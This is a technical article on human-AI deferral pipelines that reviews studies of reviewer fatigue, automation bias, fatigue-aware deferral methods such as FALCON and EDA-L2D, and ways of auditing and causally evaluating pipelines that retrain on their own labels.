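*Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2020) compared mammogram readings by 197 radiologists. Specificity, the share of cancer-free cases that a reader correctly calls normal, was 82.74% between 8 and 10 a.m. and 71.70% between 10 a.m. and noon. At those rates, 1,000 cancer-free women would receive 173 false alarms in the earlier period and 283 in the later one.

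*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites this drop as evidence that reviewers' accuracy changes over time, but results from later in the day make the drop harder to attribute to fatigue. Specificity was back at 81.39% between 2 and 4 p.m., then fell to 73.95% between 4 and 6 p.m. Radiologists may have tired before lunch, recovered and tired again, but Alshabibi and colleagues analysed existing workshop records, which show when each reading took place but not how long the radiologist had been working. They adjusted for experience and fellowship training, but the readers in some time slots may still have differed in other ways. They found that time of day had no significant effect on how many cancers the radiologists detected.

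A third of the workshop cases were malignant, far more than in ordinary screening. *Time of day and mammographic reader performance in a population-based breast cancer screening programme* reports a small trend in the opposite direction in real screening, where specificity rose through the day and sensitivity, the share of cancers found, gradually fell.

The evidence from CT scans is more consistent with fatigue. Kliewer, Mao and colleagues found that error rates in abdominal scans were highest in the late morning and at the end of the workday, even after they allowed for the number of scans in each hour. According to AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours*, 32 radiology fellows made errors that affected patients' care in 2% of daytime readings and 3% of night readings. Patients scanned at night are probably sicker, which could explain some of the gap.

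Large declines seem to be rare in short, easy tasks. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* examined 2,571 crowdworkers who each labelled 200 small photographs. Only 18 (0.7%) became less accurate by more than ten percentage points in the second half of the session. Fatigue therefore depends heavily on the task, and a company can't safely rely on figures from another profession.

### Harder cases and different base rates

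A deferrer changes the reviewers' work even if they don't get tired. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied a system that checks wildlife photographs for animals and defers the roughly 1% on which the model is least certain. Individual volunteers had been right on 96.1% of a broader set of photographs. When 198 people recruited online judged deferred photographs without any message about the model, they were right on 58.4%.

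The two figures come from different people, and the researchers chose the deferred photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. A more worrying result is that people were less accurate on the photographs the model got wrong. Participants who did not see the model's prediction were right on 50.5% of these, when guessing would give 50%, and on 66.3% of the photographs the model classified correctly.

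The model was right on 57.7% of all the deferred photographs in the test set. At the rates above, these participants would have been right on about 0.577 × 66.3 + 0.423 × 50.5 = 59.6%. Deferring would have raised accuracy by two percentage points, compared with the 38 points expected under an assumed human accuracy of 96.1%.

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) used a deferrer that takes people's strengths into account. In their experiment with 196 people, those who got the delegated images were more accurate and more satisfied with the task than those who got a random selection. Hemmer and colleagues attribute both effects to people's greater belief in their own ability. However, the groups saw different images, and the delegated ones may have been easier for people, so the experiment does not show that delegating an image makes people more accurate on it.

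Deferral also changes how common each answer is. About 30% of the wildlife photographs contained animals, but 46% of the deferred ones did (603 of 1,297). This matters because the right conclusion from a piece of evidence depends on the base rate. Suppose a fraud analyst notices a pattern that is four times as common in fraudulent payments as in honest ones. The chance that a payment with this pattern is fraudulent is 80% if half of the payments in the queue are fraudulent, but only about 4% if 1% are.

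An analyst used to a queue where fraud is common may raise too many false alarms on a random audit sample, where fraud is rare. People also tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones, so analysts tend to miss a larger share of the fraud when almost every case is harmless. Accuracy measured on a queue with one base rate may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on a queue with another.

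### What should reviewers know about the hand-over?

Bondi and colleagues also varied what participants saw next to each photograph: a message that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, both, or neither. The table shows participants' accuracy. The figures in the last column are approximate because they come from the published averages.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
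| No message about deferral | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Message that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

Participants were more accurate when they saw the deferral message and less accurate when they saw the model's prediction. Bondi and colleagues think the message led people to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder. If so, the benefit might fade in a working pipeline, where reviewers would see the message on every case. Each participant in the study saw it on only half of the photographs, which made those stand out.

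Hemmer and colleagues found no difference in accuracy or satisfaction between people who knew that a model had delegated the images and people who did not.

A deferral message may be riskier when the model defers only some of the decisions in a case. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, based on real records. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them, and each condition had its own treatment. The clinicians first judged three patients without AI. For the next six, one group saw all of the model's predictions, while the other saw "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few correct ones.

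The table covers only the predictions that the system would withhold, about 89% of which were wrong.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the predictions still shown drew their attention to other conditions. Before starting, this group had to confirm that a deferral did not mean the condition was either present or absent, so a clear explanation was not enough to prevent the problem.

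Because the cases without AI always came first, anything else that changed during the survey could have contributed to the increase in missed treatments. The increase was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small for a firm comparison between these groups.

These results undermine the common practice of predicting a pipeline's performance from people's past answers, on the assumption that they would answer deferred cases the same way. In this experiment, that method would have predicted 62% accuracy, but actual accuracy was 55%. In a closed pipeline, the additional errors would also enter the training data. Of every 100 conditions that needed treatment, 42 rather than 31 would be labeled "no treatment".

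### Cases that reviewers no longer see

As coverage rises, the model takes over cases that reviewers used to practise on. Suppose the engineer at the hiring company used to judge 50 applications a month, most of them routine, and now judges ten, all of them uncertain. The engineer may get better at judging uncertain applications but become worse at recognising ordinary ones. If the classifier fails or the company withdraws it, the engineer will have to judge all 50 again while out of practice.

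The experiments above are too short to measure loss of skill, which may happen over months. Participants spent 20 to 30 minutes on the wildlife study and about 20 on the clinical one. The loss would also be hard to detect in a closed pipeline, because the engineer no longer answers the kinds of cases that would reveal it.

Having people review a random sample of the cases that the model would have decided alone could help with both problems. If the classifier accepts 800 applications a month, reviewing 5% of them would give each of four employees ten routine applications. That would provide some practice and a record of how each person handles ordinary cases, though ten a month may not be enough to maintain a skill.

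### FALCON: deferring by workload

Two methods from 2026 try to adjust deferral as a reviewer's accuracy changes. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, present FALCON, which counts how many cases the reviewer has already handled in the session. They call this number the workload, ρ, and assume that the reviewer's accuracy follows the curve

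$$w(\rho)=\begin{cases}w_0+(w_{\text{peak}}-w_0)\left(\dfrac{\rho}{\hat\rho L}\right)^2 & \text{if }\rho\leq\hat\rho L\\[6pt] w_{\text{base}}+\dfrac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+\exp[k(\rho-\bar\rho L)]} & \text{if }\rho>\hat\rho L\end{cases}$$

Accuracy rises from w₀ to w_peak as the reviewer warms up (first line), then falls towards w_base as the reviewer tires (second line). The peak comes after ρ̂L reviews and the midpoint of the decline after ρ̄L, where L is the number of cases in the session, including those the model decides. The parameter k sets how steep the decline is.

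In one of the paper's examples, accuracy starts at 0.9, peaks at 1 and falls towards 0.7, with k = 0.1, ρ̂ = 0.05 and ρ̄ = 0.375. For a session of 100 cases, the reviewer peaks after five reviews. The accuracies after 20 and 60 reviews are

$$w(20)=0.7+\frac{0.3}{1+e^{-1.75}}=0.956\qquad w(60)=0.7+\frac{0.3}{1+e^{2.25}}=0.729$$

If the classifier is right on 80% of a certain kind of case, the reviewer is a better choice than the classifier after 20 reviews, an equally good one after about 44, and a worse one after 60.

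Every deferral adds one to the workload and so affects later reviews. FALCON therefore learns by reinforcement learning, trying out decisions in many simulated sessions and getting a reward for each correct final answer. It also has a workload budget, which sets a lower and an upper limit on the average share of cases deferred. For a coverage of about 40%, the limits are 55% and 65%, and a penalty grows whenever the average goes outside them. The budget doesn't cap the number of cases deferred in any one session.

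#### Results by coverage

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four other deferral methods on four image collections, using simulated reviewers. FALCON was the most accurate at every level of coverage, and its advantage was particularly clear at high coverage. The table shows accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage. The last three rows use the 100-category photographs and fatigue patterns that the methods were not specifically trained on.

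| Test | FALCON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 100 categories | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Colon tissue | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Emotions in photographs | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| Mouse bone | 86.1 | 84.6 |
| Reviewer who barely tires | 79.7 | 77.3 |
| Normal fatigue | 76.2 | 71.6 |
| Rapid fatigue | 71.7 | 67.5 |

When the reviewer barely tired, splitting the work between the model and the reviewer was no better than giving it all to one of them. When the reviewer tired at a normal or rapid rate, splitting the work beat using either alone, because the pipeline could use the reviewer's good early answers and leave more of the remaining cases to the model.

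Tracking fatigue probably did not produce FALCON's lead over the other methods. In the simulation, the reviewer's chance of being right depends on the workload and not on the case. If the reviewer takes n cases, the expected number of correct answers is w(1) + w(2) + … + w(n), regardless of which cases they are or when they arrive. At a fixed n, the best policy is therefore for the model to keep the cases it is most likely to get right. Knowing the workload helps to decide how many cases to defer, but not which ones. FALCON's advantage at equal coverage probably comes from better predictions of the classifier's mistakes, or from spreading reviews more evenly across sessions.

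Tracking fatigue could matter more with real people, who may lose more accuracy on hard cases than on easy ones. Zhang and colleagues leave this possibility for future work, as they do differences in how tiring cases are. Their simulated reviewers also never recover during a session, so a break has no effect.

Another test used a fatigue curve from real mammogram readers, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. FALCON again did best, but the test applied the curve to simulated answers about colon tissue.

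Once trained, FALCON needs only a count of completed reviews, which any pipeline can keep. Training it is harder in a closed pipeline, because that requires correct answers to the training cases and a realistic range of fatigue curves. A company with no independent answers would have to guess how quickly its reviewers tire.

### EDA-L2D: following the reviewer's record

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* introduces EDA-L2D, which does not assume a particular fatigue curve. Its main version uses a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier cases and updates it after each one. To decide whether to defer, the network uses this memory, the current case's features, and whether the reviewer's last checked answer was right. A simpler version learns a separate deferral rule for each position in the session.

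During training, the network gets feedback on whether the reviewer was right on every case. Once deployed, it can learn this only for the cases it defers, and only if someone checks the reviewer's answer. Suppose it defers the twelfth case, learns that the reviewer was right, and handles the next eight itself. When the 21st case arrives, its latest information about the reviewer is nine cases old. If it stops deferring because the reviewer seems tired, it gets no evidence of whether the reviewer has recovered, so the paper suggests deferring a case occasionally to check.

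In the first of three experiments, simulated reviewers sorted photographs into ten categories. Their accuracy followed curves from three of the 18 crowdworkers whose accuracy had dropped. In the second, a simulated radiologist read chest X-rays over a working week. The third used tweets and three invented accuracy curves. The table compares ordinary deferral, which ignores time, with the recurrent version of EDA-L2D. The X-ray results are measured in AUROC and the others in accuracy.

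| Test | Ordinary deferral | EDA-L2D |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, sharp late decline | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Photographs, temporary lapse | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| Photographs, gradual changes | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| X-rays, general radiology | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| X-rays, emergency department | 0.774 | 0.806 |
| Tweets, steady decline | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Tweets, warm-up then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Tweets, improvement with practice | 93.0% | 93.9% |

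The X-ray gains are weak evidence about real radiologists. The weekly pattern came from a study that measured how closely trainees' drafts of 117,402 reports matched the final versions. When the researchers scaled this pattern to the accuracy range of real radiologists, accuracy changed too little over the week to affect any deferral decisions. They therefore exaggerated the pattern until accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%, and they call the result a stress test. The steady decline in the tweet experiment was also extreme, taking the reviewer from 100% to 55% accuracy in ten tweets.

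The photograph experiment was the most realistic, because the researchers also replayed the three crowdworkers' actual answers. EDA-L2D improved accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last gain was within the margin of error. But the researchers had derived the accuracy curves for training from those same answers. The replay therefore shows that EDA-L2D can exploit a decline it was trained on, but not that it would work in the same person's next session.

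#### Late, wrong or missing feedback

The recurrent network performed almost as well without any feedback on the reviewer's answers, because most of the improvement came from what it had learned in training about how a session typically goes. For the crowdworker with the sharp decline, feedback added 0.36 percentage points. The gain fell to 0.15 points when results reached the network only every ten cases, 0.25 when it received a random quarter of them, and 0.27 when 30% of them were wrong. For the other two, feedback never added more than 0.05 points.

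Feedback was more useful when the reviewer behaved in a new way. When the reviewer's accuracy temporarily dropped by a further 15 percentage points, feedback added between 0.20 and 0.58 points during the drop. The learned pattern could also be misleading. The recurrent version did 1.58 points worse than ordinary deferral when sessions ran ten cases longer than in training and the third crowdworker's accuracy was ten points lower than expected.

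A closed pipeline could use EDA-L2D without feedback, but would still need correct answers to learn the pattern. Its stored labels can't supply them when one reviewer decides a case alone, because the label is then that reviewer's own answer, and the reviewer would appear perfect however tired they were. The test with wrong feedback doesn't cover this problem, because it introduced errors at random, whereas a closed pipeline's errors would always mark the reviewer's wrong answers as correct.

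### When tired answers become labels

In a closed pipeline, a tired reviewer's mistakes also enter the training data. If accuracy follows the FALCON curve above, a reviewer who takes 60 cases in a session would make about 1.4 mistakes in the first 30 and 6 in the next 30. The classifier would learn equally from both halves unless the pipeline stored each answer's position in the session and gave late answers less weight.

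Fatigue does more damage if certain kinds of cases tend to arrive late in the day. Suppose the hiring company's reviewers work through applications in order of arrival, and applications from another time zone come in at the end of the day. Tired reviewers would judge most of those applicants, and the classifier could learn their mistakes as a pattern about people from that region. Shuffling each day's applications would spread the mistakes more evenly.

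Committees protect less well against errors late in a shift. Each reviewer is right 95.6% of the time after 20 reviews and 72.9% after 60. If three reviewers err independently, their majority vote is right 99.4% of the time after 20 reviews, but only 82% after 60.

A closed pipeline can test for fatigue without known correct answers by occasionally showing reviewers a case they have already judged. On yes-or-no cases with independent errors, a reviewer with the accuracies above who first judged a case while fresh would give the same answer again 92% of the time when fresh and 71% when tired. The test would miss some fatigue if reviewers remembered their earlier answers or made the same mistake on a case twice. It also can't detect a prejudice that never changes.

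Records of reviewers' accuracy can harm the reviewers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* warns that employers could use them to monitor people, and recommends using them only for deferral decisions. Reviewers who expect the company to use the repeated cases against them also have a reason to look for repeats and copy their earlier answers, which would make the test useless.

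## How can the whole pipeline be evaluated?

Suppose a pipeline receives 100,000 cases and defers 10,000 of them. The model would get 30% of the deferred cases wrong and gets 1% of the rest wrong, so its true error rate is (3,000 + 900) / 100,000 = 3.9%. A company that checks the model only against its reviewers' answers would estimate the rate at 30%. The deferrer picked those 10,000 cases because the model was likely to fail on them, so they don't represent the 90,000 that nobody reviewed.

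If reviewers are right on 85% of the deferred cases, they get 1,500 wrong. With the model's 900 errors on the cases it kept, the pipeline is wrong on (1,500 + 900) / 100,000 = 2.4% of cases. A closed pipeline that scores itself against its stored labels would find none of these errors, because every label is the answer that the pipeline gave. The reviewers' labels would also give a wrong estimate of the model's 30% error rate on deferred cases. On yes-or-no cases, the model would disagree with the reviewers 36% of the time if their errors were independent, and 15% of the time if the reviewers' mistakes all fell on cases that the model also got wrong.

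### Audit samples

An audit sample avoids both errors. The company draws cases at random, including ones that the model decided alone, and someone outside the loop judges them without seeing the earlier answer. If the company audits 1,000 of the 90,000 automated cases and finds 10 errors, the estimated error rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%, or about 430 to 1,650 wrong decisions among all the automated cases. Finding 40 errors in 4,000 cases would narrow the interval to between 0.7% and 1.4%, so auditing four times as many cases roughly halves its width. Finding no errors in 1,000 cases would still be compatible with an error rate of almost 0.4%.

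Deferred cases also need to be audited, and at a higher rate than automated ones, because errors are more common among them. At the error rates above, 1,000 audits give the most precise estimate when about 715 are of automated cases and 285 are of deferred ones. Weighting the two results by 0.9 and 0.1 then estimates the pipeline's error rate with a standard error of 0.40 percentage points, compared with 0.48 for a simple random sample of 1,000 cases.

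Auditors' mistakes matter most when the model is good. If the model is wrong on 1% of yes-or-no cases and the auditor on 2%, they will disagree on about 30 cases in 1,000, and the auditor will be wrong in about 20 of them. Counting every disagreement as a model error would put the model's error rate at about 3%, three times the true rate. A second panel can settle those 30 disagreements with little work, but it won't find the cases where the auditor and the model made the same mistake.

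### Deferral as a treatment

A company may also want to know how much its reviewers improve accuracy. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) measures this the way medical researchers measure the effect of a drug, with deferral as the treatment and a correct answer as the outcome. Each case has two potential outcomes, one if the model answers and one if the reviewer does. The effect of deferring a case is 1 if only the reviewer would be right, −1 if only the model would be, and 0 otherwise.

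In medicine, nobody can observe both outcomes, because a patient either takes the drug or doesn't. A deferral pipeline often can, by running the model on the deferred cases and keeping its unused answers. If n₁ of n cases are deferred, mᵢ is the reviewer's answer, hᵢ the model's and yᵢ the correct one, the average effect on the deferred cases is

$$\tau=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\,\text{deferred}}\big(\mathbf{1}[m_i=y_i]-\mathbf{1}[h_i=y_i]\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{gain in overall accuracy}=\frac{n_1}{n}\,\tau$$

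In the opening example, τ is 85 − 70 = 15 percentage points, and the overall gain is a tenth of that, 1.5 points, which matches the fall in the error rate from 3.9% to 2.4%. Evaluations usually report only the overall gain, but τ, the effect per deferred case, is a better guide to whether reviews are worth their price. If a wrong decision costs 1 and a review costs 0.2, the average review in this example prevents a loss of 0.15, so the company spends more on reviews than it saves.

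#### Results for seven systems

Palomba and colleagues trained seven deferral systems on one artificial dataset and four real ones. The real datasets were everyday images in ten categories, galaxy images, tweets and chest X-rays, all with answers from real people. The table shows the results for a target coverage of 90%. Each cell gives the effect on deferred cases in percentage points, then the whole pipeline's accuracy in percent. A dagger marks effects that did not pass the paper's significance threshold, which is strict because it accounts for 665 tests.

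| System | Artificial | Everyday images | Galaxies | Tweets | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 34.5 / 67.7 | 32.0 / 96.4 | 10.5† / 85.0 | 25.5 / 90.4 | 25.3 / 87.2 |
| Compared confidence | 39.3 / 67.7 | 27.7 / 96.5 | 9.6† / 85.3 | 31.8 / 90.7 | 35.2 / 88.5 |
| Differentiable triage | 37.0 / 70.5 | −0.5† / 90.8 | −11.9 / 81.7 | 3.4† / 81.5 | 3.3† / 68.5 |
| Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate | 41.4 / 67.1 | 19.3 / 95.5 | 10.2† / 83.4 | 22.2 / 89.4 | 32.0 / 87.6 |
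| One-vs-all surrogate | 40.0 / 67.6 | 25.4 / 96.2 | 2.4† / 84.3 | 21.3 / 89.9 | 19.4† / 85.2 |
| Realizable surrogate | 39.8 / 71.2 | 28.6 / 96.7 | 8.9† / 84.9 | 29.5 / 90.8 | 17.9 / 85.0 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 40.2 / 73.2 | 30.6 / 95.8 | 7.2† / 85.3 | 46.8 / 88.3 | 88.7 / 63.2 |

The compared-confidence system compares the classifier's confidence with a second model's estimate of how likely the reviewer is to be right. Differentiable triage trains the classifier only on cases where it does better than the reviewer.

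A large effect can reflect a weak classifier rather than a good pipeline. Asymmetric softmax had by far the largest effect on X-rays, 88.7 points, but its pipeline was the least accurate. When its classifier decided every case, it answered a yes-or-no question correctly only 51.2% of the time, so almost any reviewer would have improved on it. The plain confidence threshold, which ignores the reviewer, was within 1.3 points of the most accurate system on all four real datasets. Each result comes from a single split of the data, so small differences between systems mean little.

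The effect also tends to grow as the pipeline defers fewer cases, because the cases it still defers are those where a reviewer helps most. For the compared-confidence system on everyday images, the effect rose from 12.7 points at 70% coverage to 27.7 points at 90%, while overall accuracy fell from 97.8% to 96.5%. A company that chose its coverage to maximise the effect per deferred case would defer too few cases.

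On galaxies, the classifiers were more accurate than the people. Deferring every case gave 74.3% accuracy, while most of the classifiers alone reached about 84%. Palomba and colleagues conclude that a deferral system would not improve on full automation there. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because six of the seven estimated effects at 90% coverage were positive but too uncertain to pass the threshold. The test also measured agreement with a crowd, since the "correct" answer was the majority view of 30 annotators, one of whom was the reviewer.

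The effect of deferral can differ between groups of people. For the most accurate system on X-rays, deferral at 80% coverage raised accuracy by 26.2 points for male patients and 14.5 points for female patients. Only the first increase was statistically significant, and Palomba and colleagues infer that deferral benefited men but not women. However, the 11.7-point difference between the two effects has a standard error of about 7, so it could easily be due to chance, and at 60% coverage the effects were almost equal (15.5 and 14.0 points).

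#### When the model's answers are missing

An evaluator may not have the model's answers to deferred cases, because running the model can be expensive or because its owner refuses to give unused predictions to an outside auditor. A hospital that transfers some patients from doctors to a model has the reverse problem, because it doesn't know what the doctors would have said about those patients.

Palomba and colleagues then use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below the deferral threshold. Suppose reviewers are right on 82% of the cases that barely qualified for review, and the model is right on 78% of those that barely missed it. The two sets should be almost equally difficult, so the four-point difference estimates the effect of deferring a case at the threshold. The method fits a line to the results on each side, giving the nearest cases the most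 weight, and measures the gap between the lines at the threshold. A positive gap suggests deferring more cases, and a negative one fewer. At the coverage with the highest accuracy, the gap should be close to zero.

The comparison is valid only if the model's accuracy and the reviewer's accuracy both change smoothly around the threshold. No test can confirm this, but three checks can cast doubt on it:

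- The number of cases should not jump at the threshold, since a jump suggests that something is pushing cases across it.
- Characteristics that deferral cannot affect, such as a patient's age, should not jump there.
- Accuracy should not jump at made-up thresholds elsewhere.

On the artificial data, the estimates had the right signs. For asymmetric softmax, the gap was −35.6 points at 20% coverage and +48.5 points at 60%, and accuracy peaked in between. But the estimates at 40% and 50% coverage were −34.5 and +28.8 points, statistically compatible with zero only because they were so imprecise. On the real datasets, even the direction of the effect was unclear from most estimates. The X-ray test set had fewer than 900 cases, and only a fraction of those were near any threshold. Most of the clear results came from the galaxy images, where the checks failed because the deferral scores were bunched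 around one value.

### Where a closed pipeline breaks the method

Both estimates require correct answers. If a closed pipeline uses its stored labels instead, the reviewer counts as right on every deferred case. The estimated effect of deferral then equals the share of deferred cases on which the model disagreed with the reviewer, so it can't be negative, however bad the reviewers are. The discontinuity estimate is more misleading if the pipeline also stores the model's answers as labels. Measured accuracy is then 100% on both sides of the threshold, and the gap of zero would normally indicate that the threshold is ideal.

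An audit of cases near the threshold would solve this, but it would have to be large. With 500 independent labels on each side, a gap of four points has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the company still couldn't be confident that deferring more cases would help.

Palomba and colleagues assume that deferring one case does not change the outcome of any other. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference, and a closed pipeline has at least three sources of it, even when the labels are perfect. A deferred case lengthens the queue for the cases behind it, tires the reviewer, and adds a label that changes the next model.

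Fatigue alone can reverse an evaluation's result. In the FALCON example, the reviewer was a better choice than the classifier after 20 reviews but a worse one after 60, so an evaluation at a light workload would be wrong for a heavier one.

Queues have a similar effect. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues, 2024) studies programmes in which staff contact people who have lapsed, such as tuberculosis patients in Kenya who stop confirming that they have taken their medicine. In the paper's model, the benefit stays constant while there are enough staff, then shrinks as people wait longer. In an illustrative example with ten staff, the programme raises the share of time patients spend on treatment by about 15 percentage points when it has up to 26 patients, 8 points with 52 and 4 points with 100.

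A small pilot can show a benefit that disappears at full scale. Enrolling more people can make a trial less likely to detect a real effect, because the effect shrinks faster than the precision improves. Boutilier and colleagues recommend reporting service levels with every estimate. For a deferral pipeline, that means stating how many cases each reviewer had and how long the cases waited.

Retraining spreads the effect of a review to cases that no one reviewed. If a reviewer changes the decision on one applicant with a career break, the next classifier may make better decisions about 50 similar applicants, or worse ones if the reviewer was wrong. Measuring only the effect on the deferred case misses these changes.

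The discontinuity estimate is also limited to cases near the threshold, so it gives no information about confident mistakes, which are far from it. Palomba and colleagues note that data from several thresholds can extend the estimate to the range between them. A pipeline that raises its threshold when the queue is long would produce such data automatically, but reviewers are also tired or rushed when it is busy, so busy and quiet periods would differ in more than the threshold.

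### What to measure over time

Accuracy varies with coverage, so a curve showing accuracy at each level of coverage is more useful than a single figure. Savings in reviewers' time also vary with coverage. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of breast screening studies, does not average their reported workload reductions because it considers the saving "a configuration parameter, not a property of the technology", chosen by whoever sets the threshold.

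The company should also report errors among automated cases separately. The table gives an invented example of a pipeline over three rounds of retraining.

| Round | Coverage | Error, automated cases | Error, deferred cases | Overall error | Automated errors per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.0% | 12% | 3.2% | 80 |
| 2 | 90% | 1.5% | 14% | 2.8% | 135 |
| 3 | 95% | 2.2% | 16% | 2.9% | 209 |

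Overall error is lower in round 3 than in round 1. But the number of wrong decisions that no person saw has more than doubled, and both the model and the reviewers have become less accurate on the cases they handle. The lower accuracy could be harmless, since the model has taken over harder cases and left the hardest to the reviewers. It could also mean that retraining has damaged the model.

The company can distinguish these explanations by running the old and new models on the same audited cases. Suppose the old model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 cases and the new one on 38. If these results came from two separate samples, the difference could easily be due to chance. With the same cases, the company can also count how many of the old errors the new model corrected and how many new ones it introduced. If it corrected 18 and introduced 6, two equally accurate models would produce a split that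 uneven only about 2% of the time. The company should compare each new model with the first one as well as with its predecessor, because a series of small declines can add up even if no single one is detectable.

Measuring gaps in error rates between groups requires a separate audit sample for each group. Even if 200 applicants with long career breaks were audited, finding 10 errors would give an interval of 2.4% to 9% for their error rate, which is too wide to detect anything but a large gap.

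Averaging only finished cases can understate delay. If 90 of 100 deferred cases took an average of two hours and the other ten have been waiting for 30 hours, this average is two hours. Reporting the share of all cases decided within a deadline avoids this problem. Reviewers' hours should include time spent on audits and repeat reviews, or a pipeline that skips audits will look more efficient.

### Comparing evaluation designs

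#### Frozen test sets

A frozen test set is a fixed collection of past cases with independent labels. It is easy to reuse and good for comparing model versions, because nothing else changes between tests. But it doesn't capture the effects of queues or reviewer fatigue, and its recorded human answers can't show how people would respond to a new interface. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* similarly notes that most mammography studies have used historical data, which limits their ability to assess effects on clinical practice. A frozen set also becomes dated, and developers who choose every new version by its score on the same 500 cases will gradually fit the model to them. Adding some new audited cases each round, and reporting results on them separately, helps with both problems.

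#### Randomised comparisons

A randomised comparison can measure the combined effect of the model, the deferrer and the reviewers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial in Swedish breast screening. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent low- and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and gave the radiologists advice. The control group had standard reading by two radiologists. A radiologist still read every examination, so the trial did not test full automation.

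The screening trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years of the last one. This measure doesn't depend on the radiologists' own labels, and a closed pipeline lacks such an independent check. Using it requires a very large trial. HealthDay (2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, among 105,934 women in total. The difference of 0.21 has a standard error of about 0.25, so the trial could support a finding that AI-assisted screening was not worse by more than a set margin, but not that it reduced interval cancers.

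Randomising cases is not enough for a fair comparison if both pipelines keep learning. In *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, Si (2023) simulated a video platform that compared two ranking rules while retraining its models on users' behaviour. The table shows the error in the estimated effect on the share of short videos, and how often each method found a difference between two identical rules, which a sound test would do 5% of the time.

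| Training during the test | Average error (points) | Spread across 100 tests (points) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules' data pooled | 1.8 | 0.2 | 4% |
| Models frozen | 1.1 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Separate data for each rule | −0.3 | 1.5 | 94% |
| Weighted data | 0.2 | 0.4 | 45% |

Pooling the data gives a precise but wrong estimate, because each rule's model is also trained on users who saw the other rule. Training each model only on its own rule's users removes most of this error but produces constant false alarms, because the usual formula treats every user as an independent observation. In fact, all users under one rule share a model whose training depended partly on chance. The standard error came out at 0.1 points with this formula, when the true spread was 1.5. Si's weighted method trains both models on all the data but gives more weight in each model to examples typical of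 its own rule. If the data were split evenly between the rules, an example with a 70% chance of coming from the new rule would count 1.4 times in the new rule's model and 0.6 times in the old rule's model.

The separate-data result suggests that the sample size for evaluating a deferral system should be counted in pipelines as well as cases. A company with ten regional offices could give five of them the new system, keep each office's labels and reviewers separate, and treat each office as one observation. Ten observations is a small sample, but it would reflect the real uncertainty.

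Shared labels can also make the worse system look better in a test. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves this for simple recommendation algorithms. The same could happen if one version of the hiring pipeline sends a random 2% of confident cases to review and another sends none. When they share labels, the second version learns from the first one's reviews without sending any of these cases itself, so it looks better. Once it runs alone, it no longer gets those labels and its mistakes persist. In the paper's setting, the true advantage of the algorithm that explores grows in proportion to the number of users, but the test shows a small advantage for the other one. Sharing data does not reverse the result if the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much.

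They also propose checking the comparison during rollout. Companies usually introduce a new system in stages, giving it perhaps 10% of the traffic, then 30%, then 50%. If overall performance gets worse as the apparent winner gets more traffic, the comparison was probably wrong.

The company can also switch all cases between two systems from week to week. It then doesn't have to divide its staff, but one system's backlog carries over into the other's week, and so do its labels unless the company keeps them separate. The weeks may also differ for unrelated reasons, such as a seasonal rise in applications.

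#### Cases held out from intervention

An audit can establish who was right, but not what would have happened if the company had not acted on a prediction. That requires people for whom the prediction plays no part, as in the hold-out sets that Liley and colleagues suggested. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, work out how large such a group should be. If each held-out person loses k on average, and a model trained on n people costs everyone else about a/n each through its errors, the total cost in a population of N is roughly

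$$kn+\frac{aN}{n}\quad\text{which is smallest at}\quad n=\sqrt{\frac{aN}{k}}$$

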